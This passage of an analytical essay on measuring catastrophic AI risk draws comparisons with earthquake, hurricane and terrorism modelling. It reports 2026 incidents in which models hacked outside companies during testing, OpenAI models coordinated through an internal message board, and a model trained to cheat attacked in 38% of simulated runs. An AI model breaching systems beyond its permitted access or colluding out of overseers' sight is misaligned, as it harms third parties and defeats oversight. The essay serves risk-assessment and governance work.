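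To turn scores into an annual rate, the analyst must also know how many runs could have produced an incident. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs out of the 481 million transcripts in its wider search, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which such an attack wasn't realistically possible. Neither rate applies to commercial use, where the safeguards would be on but far more people would use the models.

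The NRC can compare one decade with another because plant owners must report certain events. AI developers have had more discretion. Irregular informed the developers in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure.

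Public databases do not solve this problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries, and two of its entries appear to describe the same Meta incident. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the other company's systems and classes the event as harm to property. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. An analyst counting entries would record two events and could not tell how serious either was.

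Jackson and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Participants in their workshop also wanted legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a neutral body to receive the reports. They took as their example NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. A confidential system may well attract franker accounts than a compulsory one. But a rise in voluntary reports can mean either more incidents or more willingness to report them, so a regulator that wants to measure how often incidents occur needs compulsory reports for at least the more serious ones.

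### Evidence that something did not happen

The balanced rocks were useful because researchers could estimate how long each had stood and how easily it would fall. The cavities at Yucca Mountain were useful because any damage would still have been visible. A developer's logs can come close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic knows how many transcripts it searched, and logs of any misbehavior would normally still exist.

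The main weakness is that the search may have missed incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In the wider search, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. But with only four known incidents to test it on, its detection rate could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts would measure the rate much better, as long as the fakes resembled the kinds of incident that nobody had thought of.

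A log can also contain evidence that nobody notices. Fortune reported that OpenAI's researchers learned only after the breach that the company's models had been using an internal message board to help one another.

The method works much less well outside the laboratory. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because six months have passed since release without a catastrophic attack. If N groups tried to use the model for one, and each had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no attack is about:

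P(no attack) = e^(−Np)

With ten attempts and a 1% chance of success each, the chance that none succeeds is 90%. At a 10% chance of success each, it is still 37%. If nobody tried, months without an attack are no evidence about the model. The developer does not know how many attempts there were, and a biological attack might take longer than six months to prepare.

Security researchers could build something closer to a balanced rock by putting decoy computers with known weaknesses on the internet and recording every visitor. If no AI system broke into the decoys, that would put an upper limit on how often such systems attack easy targets on the internet, though a careful attacker might avoid the decoys. As with the rocks, a decoy's survival could only lower an estimate. A developer benefits from lower estimates, so an outsider should be able to check both the logs and the search.

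### Simulations and trials

Seismologists could compare simulated shaking with recordings of real earthquakes, including many small ones. AI researchers can create small events deliberately, as in an uplift study, where they ask novices to complete a difficult task and give only some of them an AI system. Developers and outside evaluators already use such studies to judge whether a new model would change the threat.

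Jackson and colleagues think these trials may become the only way to measure how much AI adds, once most criminals use it and the real-world baseline disappears. Trial researchers can still create a group without AI, if they can keep its members from using it.

The trials have to be large. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect this doubling only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times in five would take more than 400 people in each group. For a task that only one novice in a thousand can complete, no affordable trial would be big enough. Researchers would have to study easier steps and combine the results, and the errors would compound as described above.

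Researchers also have to choose a safe substitute for the real task. They can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so a study might use a harmless one, which would leave the last steps of a real attack untested. This is like checking an earthquake simulation against magnitude 4 earthquakes. The substitute is useful if the same skills matter in both tasks, but the trial cannot show whether they do.

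Cyber exercises can be more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model has to work out for itself how to attack. Jackson and colleagues consider such open-ended tests better than fixed benchmarks. The ranges can be roughly compared with the 2026 incidents, which show what models do on real networks. Gemini succeeded with basic techniques, so if a model failed on a range with equally weak passwords, the range would probably be harder to break into than some real companies. Researchers could make a better comparison if companies agreed to let a model attack their systems under supervision. They could record a prediction based on the range beforehand and compare it with the outcome, as the earthquake forecasters did.

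Simulations of a model's motives are harder to validate. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and tried eight of its current and recent models on it. None carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training can make such attacks more likely, but it does not show that the other eight models would never attack a real company. Three of them, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, come from model lines that had already done so in some form. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior this serious. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated.

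### Extrapolating from small incidents

Researchers who extrapolated from small terrorist attacks had data on thousands of deadly attacks, but their estimates of the chance of one as large as September 11 still ranged from almost zero to over a third, depending on the curve and cutoff they chose. AI incidents are less suitable for this kind of extrapolation. Jackson and colleagues note that records often omit which tools an attacker used, and that separating AI's contribution from the person's is difficult even in a well-documented attack. Catalogues of ordinary software vulnerabilities usually do not record AI's role.

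Extrapolation also requires small and large events to have the same mechanism. That is most plausible for financial losses from automated hacking, where a large loss might be the same break-in repeated at many companies. But a weakness in one widely used program could expose all those companies at once, in which case a curve fitted to separate break-ins would underestimate how often large losses occur.

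The mechanism may already have changed among the 2026 incidents. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of a model working alone, whereas OpenAI's models helped each other. A curve fitted only to incidents with one copy would give no information about what a thousand cooperating copies could do. The gap between recorded incidents and catastrophe is even wider for biological attacks, because cases of people getting bad advice from a chatbot, however many there are, do not form the lower end of a distribution of epidemics.

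### Comparing rival models

Jackson and colleagues support using several AI risk models, and point to climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting, where researchers combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. When models give different results, modelers can look for the assumption responsible.

Weather forecasters learn within days which model did better, but modelers of catastrophic AI risk get no such feedback. Suppose two models have equal weight, and one puts the rate of catastrophes at 1 in 100 per year and the other at 1 in 10,000. After three years without a catastrophe, the weights would move only to 49% and 51%. The combined estimate would therefore depend almost entirely on the modelers' initial weights.

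Jackson and colleagues also argue that agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than agreement on totals. Two models might give very different annual losses but rank three safeguards in the same order of effectiveness. Relying on rankings is a sensible use of weak models, but two models would agree on that order one time in six by chance, and more often if they shared a mistake. Several models that all left out attempts to evade a filter would probably rank that filter too high.

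Modelers could reduce shared errors by using separate groups of experts, different tests and different testing companies. Irregular's role in so many of the 2026 incidents shows how easily developers can come to depend on one supplier. The hurricane vendors all had to rely on the same storm record. AI researchers have a better chance of independence because they can create new data, if someone pays for the work.

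### Approval by a regulator

Florida's Commission published its standards, used reviewers who could read a vendor's code, and had a rule that acceptance expires. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to access and evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

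These powers may not cover the tests themselves. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can therefore inspect a model after release but may have less power over the period before it, when developers run models without their usual safeguards.

Access is of limited use without a standard. Florida's reviewers could check whether simulated hurricanes struck each part of the coast about as often as real ones. The European code of practice does not define its modeling methods. An evaluator who found that a model took harmful actions in 33% of simulated runs would have no agreed limit to compare that with. A regulator could set standards for the test itself, such as a minimum number of runs and a check on whether the model recognised the simulation. These standards would make results comparable but would not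 ensure that they were accurate.

Outside review has already helped an AI developer find its own mistake, as it did in Florida, where a vendor found an error while answering reviewers' questions. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts that led it to the fourth incident while assembling material for METR, which it had engaged to investigate. Their agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. But Anthropic chose its own investigator. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation should not audit a developer after providing services to it, and the workshop report suggests research into assigning evaluators at random.

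The participants also wanted general findings disclosed to the public and detailed attack scenarios disclosed to trusted technical bodies. Florida's trade secret rules work similarly, and they also make it hard for outsiders to challenge a review.

Renewal may be the hardest condition to meet. Impact Forecasting's hurricane model took about seven months from submission to the scheduled vote, and its acceptance was then valid for a couple of years. METR's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers only four incidents. A developer that releases a new model every two or three months would often replace the approved version before a Florida-style review had finished. Regulators could instead approve the developer's testing procedure and spot-check individual models, but they would need a rule for how large a change triggers a new review. Florida's threshold is a 1% change in estimated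 losses. No comparable measure exists for AI, and one will probably be hard to find, because the two Claude tests ranked eight models in unrelated orders.

Some safety requirements can be set without estimating how often incidents will happen. One is that test environments be cut off from the internet. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if this had been done as intended, and an inspector can check a network connection directly. An insurer can similarly cap the value it covers within 250 metres without forecasting attacks. Requiring isolation would not have prevented the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers wanted the model to have internet access, and the requirement cannot apply to commercial systems that need the internet to do their work.
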